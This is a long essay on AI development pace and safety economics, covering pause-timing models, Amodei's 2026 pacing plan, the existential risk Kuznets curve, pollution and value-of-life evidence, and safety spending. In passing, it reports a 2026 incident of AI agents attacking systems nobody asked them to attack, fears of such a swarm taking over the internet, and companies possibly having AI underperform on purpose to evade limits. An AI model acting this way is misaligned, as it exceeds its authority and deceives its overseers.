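Katja Grace, an AI researcher, collected this and many other objections to slowing AI in the December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace suspects people of treating any pressure, however small, as overwhelming. If a delay cannot last forever, for instance, they count it as no delay at all. One of Grace's counterexamples is human cloning, which hardly any country pursues, even though countries have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Cloning is a weak comparison with AI, though, because no company was earning billions from it.

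Another objection is that unused computing power builds up during a pause. The AI Futures Project worries about this most for international agreements, which could last for years and leave what it calls "dry tinder" for very fast development once they end. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

In Gan's scenario, the same growth in computing power allows more safety research, because the lab has to keep to its original pace after the learning year and puts the additional power into safety. Without that requirement, the lab could use the power to catch up. A pause therefore needs a rule for the period after it ends, which proposals for a pause often leave out.

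Others argue that early safety research is of little use because it studies the wrong systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. The models of that time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

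Gan tests how much this matters for the timing of a one-year pause in which research computing power moves to safety. In the main scenario, pausing at the beginning is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end of development, and half of what researchers learn early on is useless by then, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months. Waiting until then reduces the risk only slightly, to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the beginning.

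Waiting too long is worse than starting too early. By about month 16 of 18, another month of delay with the usual amount of safety research adds more danger than it removes, partly because little development remains for the new knowledge to make safer.

### What people at the leading labs said about pace in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. The AI Futures Project reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

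By September 2026, Amodei had come to support slowing down, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably that summer. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

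Amodei's plan aims to give companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step lets outsiders see what the company is doing but does not itself slow progress. The limits on speed come in the later steps, which depend on other companies and on governments.

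Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the AI industry would regulate itself, on terms that suit Anthropic. Bank supervisors have power because the law places them in banks, whereas evaluators who sit in Anthropic's offices are there by invitation and might hope for a job there at several times their salary. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing.

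Karpf notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favorably to Amodei's plan. The effect of a slowdown would depend heavily on its length. At the rate Gan assumes, two weeks of safety research at the usual share would remove about 4 percent of later hazard, while a year would remove about 64 percent.

### What to measure

To tell whether safeguards are keeping up, we need to measure how fast safety and capabilities progress in the same unit. One way is to compare how long new capabilities take to double the hazard of an unprotected system with how long safety research takes to halve it. The hazard rate falls only if the halving time is shorter than the doubling time.

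We also need to know how this ratio changes when development speeds up. If AI speeds up both kinds of research by the same factor, the ratio stays the same and the exposure argument holds for state risk. If safety research has to wait for human review or months of observation, the ratio worsens as development speeds up, as in the calendar example.

To measure capability, the AI Futures Project suggests a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some tests kept private to make it harder to game. Companies might still make their AI do badly on purpose to avoid tighter limits, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this. Safety has no comparable score. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The share of computing power a lab devotes to safety is easier to measure, but it shows the lab's effort rather than how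 much protection results.

One practical substitute would be to apply safety methods developed on an older model to a newer one and measure how much of their effect remains. Companies could also report how many months of safety work each new model needs before its rate of dangerous behavior is no higher than the previous model's in the same tests. If that number rises while the time between models shrinks, safeguards are falling behind.

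## Why a richer society might choose more safety

How fast safeguards improve depends partly on what people will give up for them. The wealth argument is that people will give up more as they get richer, because growth changes what they value as well as their living standards. Aschenbrenner describes both effects in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020).

Trammell and Aschenbrenner formalize the argument by imagining a single planner for the whole world who chooses, at each moment, how much potential consumption to give up for safety.

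### What the planner can trade

Let A be the level of technology, measured by the most people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. Let x be the share of A that they actually consume, so x = 1 means no sacrifice at all. Then

consumption = A × x

hazard rate = d × A^α × x^β

The constant d sets the overall level of danger. The exponent α measures how strongly better technology raises the hazard if nobody responds, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. A 10 percent improvement in technology therefore raises the hazard rate by 10 percent, and giving up 10 percent of consumption lowers it by 19 percent, because 0.9² is 0.81.

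The argument holds only if β is larger than α. In that case, a society can lower its hazard rate by holding consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. If β is smaller, that is not enough, and the society can become safe only by letting consumption shrink toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

### What income does to the trade

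The planner measures well-being with a formula that is standard in economics:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

C is consumption, in units where 1 is the level at which life is no better than death. The curvature of utility, γ (gamma), is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1.5, the value used in the simulation, doubling someone's consumption makes their next dollar worth about 65 percent less to them.

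With γ above 1, well-being also has a ceiling. When γ is 1.5, the ceiling is 2 and people today are already at about 1.33, so even infinite wealth would raise well-being by only about half. Extra years of life have no such ceiling. In the simulation, a year of life is worth about 0.8 years' consumption in 1949, 4 today and 5.7 in 25 years. The starting level of technology was chosen so that today's figure would roughly match an estimate for the United States.

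This part of the argument predates the work on existential risk. Robert Hall and Charles Jones showed in 2007 that as people grow richer, an extra day of life becomes more valuable relative to consuming more each day. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones found that a society may therefore give up some growth for safety. In the 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner adapted Jones's model, in which people buy protection against their own deaths, to a danger that the whole world's consumption creates for everyone at once.

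The ceiling on well-being also weakens the case for taking large risks to get rich. In a later paper on AI, which Faster, please! summarizes, Jones finds that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. The exception is AI that helps people live longer, because the gain and the possible loss are then both years of life.

### Why the hazard rises and then falls

The planner starts giving up consumption for safety when the benefit of giving up 1 percent exceeds the well-being people lose. The benefit is β times the hazard rate times the value of humanity's future, with later years counting for less. The loss in well-being is proportional to C^(1−γ).

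With the simulation's numbers, the cost today is a little more than twice the benefit, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology by 2 percent a year. But the cost shrinks by about 1 percent a year as people get richer, and the benefit grows by slightly more than 2 percent a year because there is more danger to remove and a better future to lose. The cost and benefit become equal after about 25 years, when the world could consume about 65 percent more than it does now and the hazard rate is a little under 0.2 percent a year.

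From that point on, the planner keeps the loss from sacrificing consumption equal to the benefit of added safety. That loss keeps shrinking as consumption grows, while the value of the future levels off because well-being has a ceiling. The hazard rate therefore has to fall too. The rise and fall of the hazard rate is called the existential risk Kuznets curve.

This pattern comes from Nancy Stokey's 1998 paper *Are There Limits to Growth?*, which used the same reasoning to explain why pollution might rise and then fall as a country develops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard formula closely resembles Stokey's formula for environmental damage. They also ask whether the danger falls fast enough for a society to survive indefinitely, a question that does not arise for pollution that only makes life worse.

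The model also shares a weakness with Stokey's, in that the planner makes no sacrifice until the turning point, whereas real governments have long paid for safety. This can be fixed by assuming that the first small sacrifices are extremely effective. The hazard then rises for a while even as safety spending grows, but the long-run results stay the same.

People who expect to be much richer later have more to lose. Faster expected growth therefore also leads the planner to increase safety spending before the extra income arrives, as long as that spending has already begun.

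### Why gamma has to exceed 1

A hazard rate that falls too slowly still adds up to certain catastrophe, and the curvature of utility determines whether it falls fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that the chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if γ is greater than 1. Changing γ and keeping the simulation's other values gives these long-run results:

| Gamma | Hazard rate in the long run | Time to halve | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
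|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 0.5% a year | never | zero |
| 1 | falls in proportion to 1/t | longer each time | zero |
| 1.5 | falls by 0.4% a year | 173 years | above zero |
| 2 | falls by 0.67% a year | 104 years | above zero |
| 3 | falls by 1% a year | 69 years | above zero |

If γ is below 1, a 1 percent raise is worth more to a rich person than to a poor one. As the future gets better, the planner values it more but also values extra consumption more. These two effects cancel out, so the hazard rate stays constant. At a rate of 0.5 percent a year, civilization would last about 200 years on average. Stopping growth early, while the hazard was still very low, could make civilization last longer, though not forever.

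If γ is above 1, a 1 percent raise matters less as people get richer, so they choose more safety. Jones's 2016 model has almost the same threshold, with catastrophe avoidable when γ is 1 or more.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics and cite several studies that put it above 1. Those studies looked at behavior such as how people save and how much they work. It is much less clear whether the same number describes how a government would trade income against extinction risk.

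### A decline of 0.4 percent a year

After the turning point, technology still pushes the hazard rate up by 2 percent a year. In the long run, the planner cuts the share of possible consumption that people enjoy by 1.2 percent a year, and with β at 2 this pushes the hazard rate down by 2.4 percent. The hazard rate therefore falls on net by 0.4 percent a year. Consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year, although technology would allow 2 percent.

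The hazard rate falls somewhat faster at first, but takes roughly a century after the peak to return to today's level. The cumulative risk ahead is 0.43 in the simulation. About 0.03 of that comes in the 25 years before the peak, and more than nine tenths comes afterward, while society is getting safer.

More effective safety spending (a larger β) would speed up the decline, but the long-run rate of decline cannot exceed (γ − 1) times the growth rate, or 1 percent a year with these numbers.

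Getting richer does almost nothing about a danger that arrives within a few years. In the 18 months of AI development that Gan studies, growth of 2 percent a year would make people 3 percent richer, and a hazard rate falling by 0.4 percent a year would drop by 0.6 percent. By comparison, Gan assumes that safety research at a lab removes 8.3 percent of later hazard every month. Much faster growth would help, but slowly. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the world would reach the turning point within two years, but the hazard rate would then fall by 6 percent a year in the long run and take more than a decade to halve.

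In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually have 20 to 100 years in mind. Another, who was mostly defending the paper, replied that other parameters could compress the curve into decades, but agreed that the long-term benefits would never arrive if AI caused a catastrophe first.

The planner can defend well against sudden danger by reacting quickly. Suppose, some time after the turning point, the planner learns overnight that technology is ten times as dangerous as everyone thought. The best response is to cut consumption by about 60 percent at once. The hazard rate then rises by only about 60 percent instead of tenfold. Real governments take months or years to impose far smaller sacrifices, and a catastrophe could happen in the meantime, however rich the society is.

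### Safety through strict regulation

In the model, the planner eventually gives up a very large share of possible consumption. A century after the turning point, technology would let people consume about seven times as much as they did at the turning point, but they consume only about twice as much, which is some 70 percent less than they could.

Sacrifices on this scale are the "severe" regulation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect growth to bring sooner. Andreessen's manifesto can be read as saying that x should never fall far below 1. If x stayed at 1 forever in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate would climb by 2 percent a year, passing 1 percent a year in a little over a century. Catastrophe would eventually be certain, and faster growth would bring it sooner.

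*Faster, please!* approvingly summarizes the wealth argument and mentions in passing that rich countries sometimes regulate too much. That may well be true of particular rules, but in the model, richer people are safer because of strict regulation of dangerous technology.

People who favor strict rules can accept the argument and still favor them. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that for some kinds of danger, the best policy is strict enough to stop consumption from growing, even as technology continues to advance. But they recommend safety measures today only if the measures are well targeted and do little to slow broad progress, so they would disagree with people who want to slow technology across the board.

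Safety policy can also make speed less harmful when each new advance brings its own danger. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects against ten risky experiments as well as against one, so running the experiments at the same time spreads the cost. Safety equipment that every laboratory needs doesn't bring this saving. The paper acknowledges that its formula exaggerates such savings, which makes its result for transition risk less general than its result for state risk.

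### One planner and many governments

The planner does not have to care much about the distant future. In the simulation, well-being a century from now counts about 14 percent as much as well-being today. But the planner must know how dangerous each technology is, count everyone's welfare and be able to enforce the decision everywhere.

Greater concern for the future would lower the hazard rate more than greater wealth would. With the simulation's values, once the hazard rate is far into its decline, doubling the world's wealth lowers it by about 13 percent, while halving the rate at which the planner discounts the future lowers it by about 43 percent. The world would have to become 16 times as rich to get the same effect. Greater wealth would help more only if γ is above 3.

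The researcher Carl Shulman objected that treating safety policy as one collective decision is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that made these decisions collectively would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, because nobody would want to detonate them. It would have prepared well enough after the SARS outbreak to stop COVID-19 early. But countries arm themselves and rush to develop dangerous technology because they fear being conquered or left behind, and Shulman argues they will do this no matter how much they consume.

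Even without an arms race, dividing responsibility among countries makes the model's outcomes much worse. Suppose the world consists of five equal countries, each of which counts only the harm to its own people. A country that gives up 1 percent of its consumption for safety gets only a fifth of the benefit. With the simulation's other values unchanged, the turning point comes about 55 years later, and the hazard rate peaks about three times as high. The chance of surviving from today onward falls from 65 percent to roughly 25 percent.

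One reply to Shulman was that neglect of future generations is a bigger obstacle to reducing existential risk than division between countries. If the United States cared equally about the whole world, it would pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce that risk, but if it stopped discounting its own future, it would pay many times more than that. Shulman answered that concern for the long term can also make conflicts worse, because it makes winning matter more. For example, when the United States was the only nuclear power, some scientists argued for a preemptive war to prevent lasting totalitarianism.

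*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) adds rivals to a model of this kind. If racing raises consumption, the competitors eventually stop once they are rich enough, so part of the wealth argument still holds. But they often race for too long and invest too little in safety. The outcome improves if they trust each other or if the leader is far enough ahead to be careful and still win. A large lead can produce the outcome the planner would choose. By that reasoning, a speed-up that narrows the gap between competitors could make everyone richer but less safe.

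### Is policy anywhere near optimal?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument that today's danger is temporary, but he doubts it for several reasons. One objection, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), is that in Aschenbrenner's draft the danger comes from consumption. That fits climate change, but people who fear AI or engineered diseases mostly blame advances in technology.

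Safety research can also create danger. A system for deflecting asteroids would protect the Earth, but its military and mining uses might make it more likely to send one toward us. Even if the best policy would end the danger, governments may not choose it. Every country would rather leave the expense to others, and politicians who face an election in a few years have little reason to protect people who are not yet born.

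Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their later model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the draft. It does meet his first objection, because the hazard rate now rises directly with the level of technology. His second objection still applies, because in their formula more sacrifice always makes people safer. On the third, they concede that the benefit of acceleration may shrink or even reverse if policy is not optimal. But they argue that slowing technology lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of getting richer sooner.

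That puts the burden of proof on people who want to slow down, but the model cannot justify putting it there. The equations don't address whether governments fail that badly, which is a political question.

The model also leaves out inequality, because everyone in it has the same income. With the simulation's values, someone who consumes a quarter of today's average would value a year of life at about one year's consumption instead of four. If the gains from a new technology go mostly to its owners, average income rises, but most people have no more reason than before to pay for safety. The owners may also have the most influence over the rules.

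Benjamin Todd, another reader of the 2019 draft, asked whether free riding and impatience made direct spending on safety much more useful than faster growth. Aschenbrenner agreed that this was possible. But safety spending might help only while it lasts, whereas a year of faster growth makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety in every later year.

Some evidence suggests that the world now spends too little on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which compares scenarios for very advanced AI, concludes that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety, and that current efforts fall short. Shulman and Thornley estimated in 2024 that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade, about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption, would reduce the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 5 percent, from 1.85 percent to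 1.75 percent or less.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this would make β at least about 87 for the first small sacrifices, compared with 2 in their simulation. With their other numbers unchanged, any β above about 5 would make it worthwhile to start paying today instead of in 25 years. Either Shulman and Thornley greatly overestimate what the money would buy, or governments are far from the policy assumed in the wealth argument.

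## Whether richer societies have in fact bought more safety

Researchers can test the wealth argument against history only for dangers smaller than extinction, and the best records cover pollution and accidental deaths. If the argument is right, these harms should fall once people can afford to reduce them, and people should give up a growing share of their income to lower their risk of death.

### Pollution rises and sometimes falls

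The environmental Kuznets curve is the claim that pollution first rises and then falls as income per person grows. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger proposed it in 1991, when environmentalists feared that free trade with the United States would make Mexico richer and more polluted. According to *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern, 2015), they compared air-quality readings from cities around the world with national incomes and found that sulfur dioxide and fine smoke peaked at incomes of about $4,000 to $5,000 per person, roughly Mexico's level at the time. Grossman and Krueger (1994), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, added river pollution and found that most of their indicators began to improve before income per person reached $8,000.

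Other researchers soon found harms that did not follow the curve. Nemat Shafik's work for the World Bank showed that access to clean water and sanitation improved from the start as incomes rose. Local air pollution rose and then fell, but municipal waste and carbon dioxide kept rising. One likely reason is that people suffer from dirty water and smoke where they live, while a country's carbon dioxide mostly harms people elsewhere or later. Rivers don't fit this explanation well, because in Shafik's data they got dirtier as countries grew richer.

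The air where people live can also improve while a country's total pollution grows, because factories often move out of crowded cities as the country develops. In a 1994 study of total emissions, Thomas Selden and Daqing Song found peaks at much higher incomes, about $10,400 for sulfur dioxide and $13,400 for nitrogen oxides.

Even these peaks depend heavily on the choice of countries. Stern and Michael Common put the peak for sulfur at $9,000 using only rich countries, and at more than $100,000 using a wider range. The usual statistical method can also find a curve where there is none. Two other researchers ran it on unrelated series of artificial data and found an apparent Kuznets curve 40 percent of the time.

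Stern and several colleagues therefore asked a different question. Over several decades, did pollution grow faster in the countries whose incomes grew faster?

| Pollutant | Extra growth in pollution for each extra 1% of income growth, at average income | Income at which pollution peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 0.89% | $2.6 million |
| Sulfur dioxide emissions | 0.85% | $101,000 |
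| Industrial greenhouse gas emissions | 0.85% | no peak |
| Other greenhouse gas emissions | 0.45% | no peak |
| Fine particles in the air | about zero | $7,018 |

The estimated peaks for carbon dioxide and sulfur are at incomes higher than any country's in the data. The peak for fine particles is within the range of incomes in the data, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of $5,414.

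Fast economic growth increased sulfur emissions by more than cleaner methods reduced them. In a country of average income with no growth, emissions fell by about 1 percent a year as cleaner methods spread. Each percentage point of growth added back about 0.85 points, so emissions would fall slightly in a country growing by 1 percent a year and rise by about 3.3 percent a year in one growing by 5 percent.

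Newer work is more favorable to the wealth argument. *Economic development, carbon emissions and climate policies* (Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, 2025) covers 191 countries from 1989 to 2022 and finds that carbon dioxide emissions per person peak at an income of about $25,000, roughly a hundredth of Stern's figure for the same gas. The two studies use different methods, and with any of these methods it is hard to separate the effect of getting richer from that of time passing. The estimates for carbon dioxide are too far apart for any particular turning point to be reliable.

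Bettarelli and colleagues count only emissions within a country's borders, so a rich country looks cleaner if it imports its steel instead of making it. But according to Stern's review, moving dirty industry abroad explains little of the fall in rich countries' emissions. A bigger problem is that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a country whose emissions have peaked still adds to the danger every year until they are close to zero.

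### Income, technology or law

Most of the reduction in pollution seems to have come from technology and rules aimed at pollution. Stern reviews studies that break emissions down by cause, and they find that cleaner ways of producing the same goods mattered more on average than a shift toward cleaner industries. Poorer countries often adopted these methods soon after richer ones. By the early 1990s, most rich countries and many poor ones had removed much of the lead from gasoline. Lead levels varied far more among poor countries than among rich ones, so a low income did not prevent a government from acting.

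Bettarelli and colleagues find that where carbon prices are higher, emissions rise less with income and peak at a lower level. Carbon taxes have the largest effect. The study compares countries that chose their own policies, so part of the difference may come from whatever led some to adopt carbon taxes.

Income can still affect safety indirectly. Richer voters may demand stricter rules, as the wealth argument implies, and richer governments can afford inspectors. But the link is weak enough that one government may act decades before another with the same income.

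The economist Kenneth Arrow and several colleagues raised the more basic objection in 1995 that growing past the turning point helps only if the damage along the way is reversible and does not stop growth itself. Smoky air clears within days once the smoke stops, but extinction is irreversible.

### What people pay to avoid death

The wealth argument also makes a prediction about individuals. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

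Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, calculate an average value of a statistical life of $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries, and $6.4 million in high-income countries. They project these figures from national income because most countries have no good estimates of their own.

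How fast the value of a statistical life rises with income matters more here than its level. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi use surveys that ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death. A 10 percent higher income goes with a value about 10 percent higher in poorer countries, but only about 5.5 percent higher in richer ones.

Richer people pay more for safety, but in affluent countries the amount rises more slowly than income, and the theory depends on it rising faster. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, doubling today's consumption would more than triple the dollar value of a year of life, whereas the surveys from rich countries imply an increase of about half. If the value of life only keeps pace with income, people will give up the same share of their income for safety however rich they get, and the hazard rate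 in the model stops falling.

Evidence from a single country over time fits the theory better. In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980* (2004), Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn used the extra pay American workers received for dangerous jobs to estimate the value of life. They found that it rose by 1.5 to 1.7 percent for every 1 percent of economic growth, close to the simulation's assumption. The theory is also about a society growing richer, so following one country over time matches it more closely than comparing countries at one moment. Still, both kinds of study measure small personal risks, and people may think differently about a remote danger to everyone.

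### Deaths on the road and at work

Road deaths per person also follow a Kuznets curve, rising and then falling as countries get richer. Elizabeth Kopits and Maureen Cropper's *Traffic fatalities and economic growth* (2005) covers 88 countries from 1963 to 1999. In poor countries, deaths per person rose with income because the number of vehicles grew faster than deaths per vehicle fell. Deaths per person began to decline once income passed about $8,600 per person in 1985 dollars.

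Income does not explain the differences in road death rates among rich countries. About 41,000 people a year die on American roads, or roughly 12 in every 100,000. That is several times the rate in Britain or Sweden, both poorer countries. At these income levels, road design, speed limits and how much people drive matter more than whether a country can afford safety.

By the government's count, about 38 people a day were killed at work in the United States in 1970 and about 15 a day in 2023, while the number of workers roughly doubled. Congress passed the main federal workplace safety law in 1970. The law probably helped, but the death rate had already been falling for decades as machines improved and people left mines and farms for offices.

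### Protection that everyone shares

Someone who buys a safer car gets most of the benefit, but protection against an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe is a public good, so it also benefits countries that let others pay for it. Carbon dioxide is the closest comparison among pollutants, and the evidence that wealth reduces carbon dioxide emissions is weak.

But countries spend less on safety than even their own interests justify. Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's usual cost-benefit method to their $400 billion program and count only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, which gives each American a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. Lowering the chance of catastrophe over ten years by a tenth of a percentage point then saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation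 uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

The benefits come later than the costs, so the method discounts them. Discounting for ten years at 7 percent a year, the highest rate US agencies use, reduces $1.27 trillion to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans alive today. With the paper's preferred estimates, including a risk reduction five times as large, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

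More than half of the itemized cost is for a biodefense plan in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, which proposed $88.2 billion for the plan's first five years. Most of the rest would pay for a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater and waterways. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion over the decade.

The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the program would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley support it with a thought experiment, asking whether the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. They find this plausible, but it is a judgment. At the cautious end of their figures, the program no longer pays for itself if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

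The United States is one of the richest countries in the world, and its agencies put a very high value on life. Americans may be rich enough to want protection from biological threats, but Congress never approved anything close to the biodefense request, even though the government's own method would justify the program.

In 2020, Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, or roughly one dollar for every $850,000 of economic output. That figure covers only work aimed specifically at existential risk, and would be far larger if it included general public health and nuclear security. It is also out of date, because AI safety alone now probably gets several times as much.

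### How much to spend on AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its economic output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of its people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

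Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks what share of income, s, a society should spend on making it safer. The best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

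That is meant as a rough lower bound. Jones's full baseline assumes that the danger comes once, after ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0.67% |
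| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Future people as numerous as today's also count | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend is zero if the risk is only 0.1 percent, or if spending works a fifth as well as in the baseline. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP was worthwhile in 65 percent of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent.

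The baseline share would come to about $4.4 trillion a year for the United States. There are far too few safety researchers to use that much money, and nobody has measured how much risk even the first billion would remove. As in the pandemic, people would probably have to bear much of the cost as lost income, for example by adopting AI more slowly. So the result supports the view that a large sacrifice could be reasonable more strongly than it supports any particular research budget.

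In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the planner may prefer not to build the most advanced AI at all if no amount of spending can eliminate the risk of extinction. This changes if well-being can rise without limit as people get richer, because the possible gains from AI can then outweigh that risk.

### What AI safety gets now

Companies do not usually report spending on AI safety separately, but it can be estimated from the number of people working on it. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety that year, 600 of them on technical research. If each person cost $300,000 a year, including overhead, the total would be about $330 million a year.

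Large companies' spending on data centers and equipment is the easiest figure to find for capabilities. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on these in 2025, about 1,200 times the estimate for safety.

This comparison exaggerates the gap. The safety figure leaves out computing power and people who work on safety only part of the time, while the investment figure includes warehouses, ordinary cloud services and the computers that serve customers. But even if the true safety figure is ten times as high and only half of the investment is for AI, the ratio is still about 60 to 1. Public money does little to close the gap. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation as a promising step.

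If the wealth argument is right, safety should take a growing share, so the trend matters more than the level. McAleese estimated that the number of people working on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Over the same years, investment by the four companies rose from roughly $150 billion to $400 billion, and a growing part of it went to AI. The safety workforce therefore grew quickly, but probably no faster than spending on capabilities.

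### Signs that wealth is buying safety

A growing safety budget is weak evidence of more safety, since almost every budget grows in a rich society. Stronger evidence would be safety taking a rising share of income, or a company continuing to spend on it when profits fall. Harm should also decline, and by more than in equally rich places that have not paid for protection. For AI, one sign would be a lab giving safety research a larger share of its computing power as its revenue grows.

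Greater wealth is most likely to lead to more safety when the people in danger can see the harm, live under the government that can reduce it, and would benefit soon. City smoke met all three conditions, but none of them holds very well for carbon dioxide or for the risk of an engineered pandemic that might start on another continent in thirty years. When most of the benefit of reducing a risk goes to people abroad or not yet born, a country can become much richer without wanting to pay much more to reduce it.

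It is also a bad sign when most of the gains from a technology go to a few companies and their investors. Those companies have more to lose from strict rules and more money to fight them, so growth can strengthen opposition to safety rules faster than it strengthens demand for them.

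## How governments responded to earlier fast-moving technologies

The wealth argument assumes that governments will regulate, and both claims about speed and politics are about when they do. Nuclear power, genetically modified crops, gene splicing, ride-hailing, Facebook's planned currency and the commercial internet all spread quickly or looked likely to. Governments restricted some of these technologies, legalized others and left the internet mostly unregulated.

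### Why rules often come late

The pacing problem arises partly because replacing outdated rules takes years of hearings, drafts and lawsuits. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how American agencies have accumulated so many procedural duties that they now avoid formal rulemaking and issue informal guidance instead, a process lawyers call ossification.

Existing law still applies to a technology that has no rules of its own. Dickinson argues that ordinary law on fraud, injury and contracts already covers most of what new technologies do, and that legislatures should usually let the courts apply it. This is reasonable for harms that leave a victim who can sue, but it offers little protection against a catastrophe, because courts mostly act after the harm is done.

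In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change before anyone fully knows its consequences. By the time the harm is visible, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) discusses this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, alongside the pacing problem. For example, when refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s, a ban would have cost little, but evidence of harm to the general public took decades to gather. By then, oil companies and carmakers had designed refineries and engines around lead.

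Speed makes the dilemma worse. Suppose researchers need ten years to learn about a harm. A technology that takes thirty years to spread will still be fairly easy to change by then, but one that takes five years will not. Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct cheaply, which usually means small units and short building times. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

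Accidents often lead governments to pass rules that had been stalled for years. The political scientist John Kingdon called such moments policy windows. American steamboats, which entered commercial service in 1807, are an early example. Between 1816 and 1848, more than 200 boiler explosions killed about 2,500 people. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838, after several disasters in quick succession, and an effective one only in 1852. Accidents usually win votes for existing proposals and rarely prompt new ones, so the resulting law depends a good deal on which proposals were ready.

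### American nuclear power

American utilities ordered reactors faster than the industry could learn from running them. In 1974, 54 reactors were operating and another 197 were on order (Davis 2011, *Prospects for Nuclear Power*). The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, predicted that reactors would supply half the country's electricity by the end of the century. Then orders collapsed, and utilities completed fewer than half of the 197.

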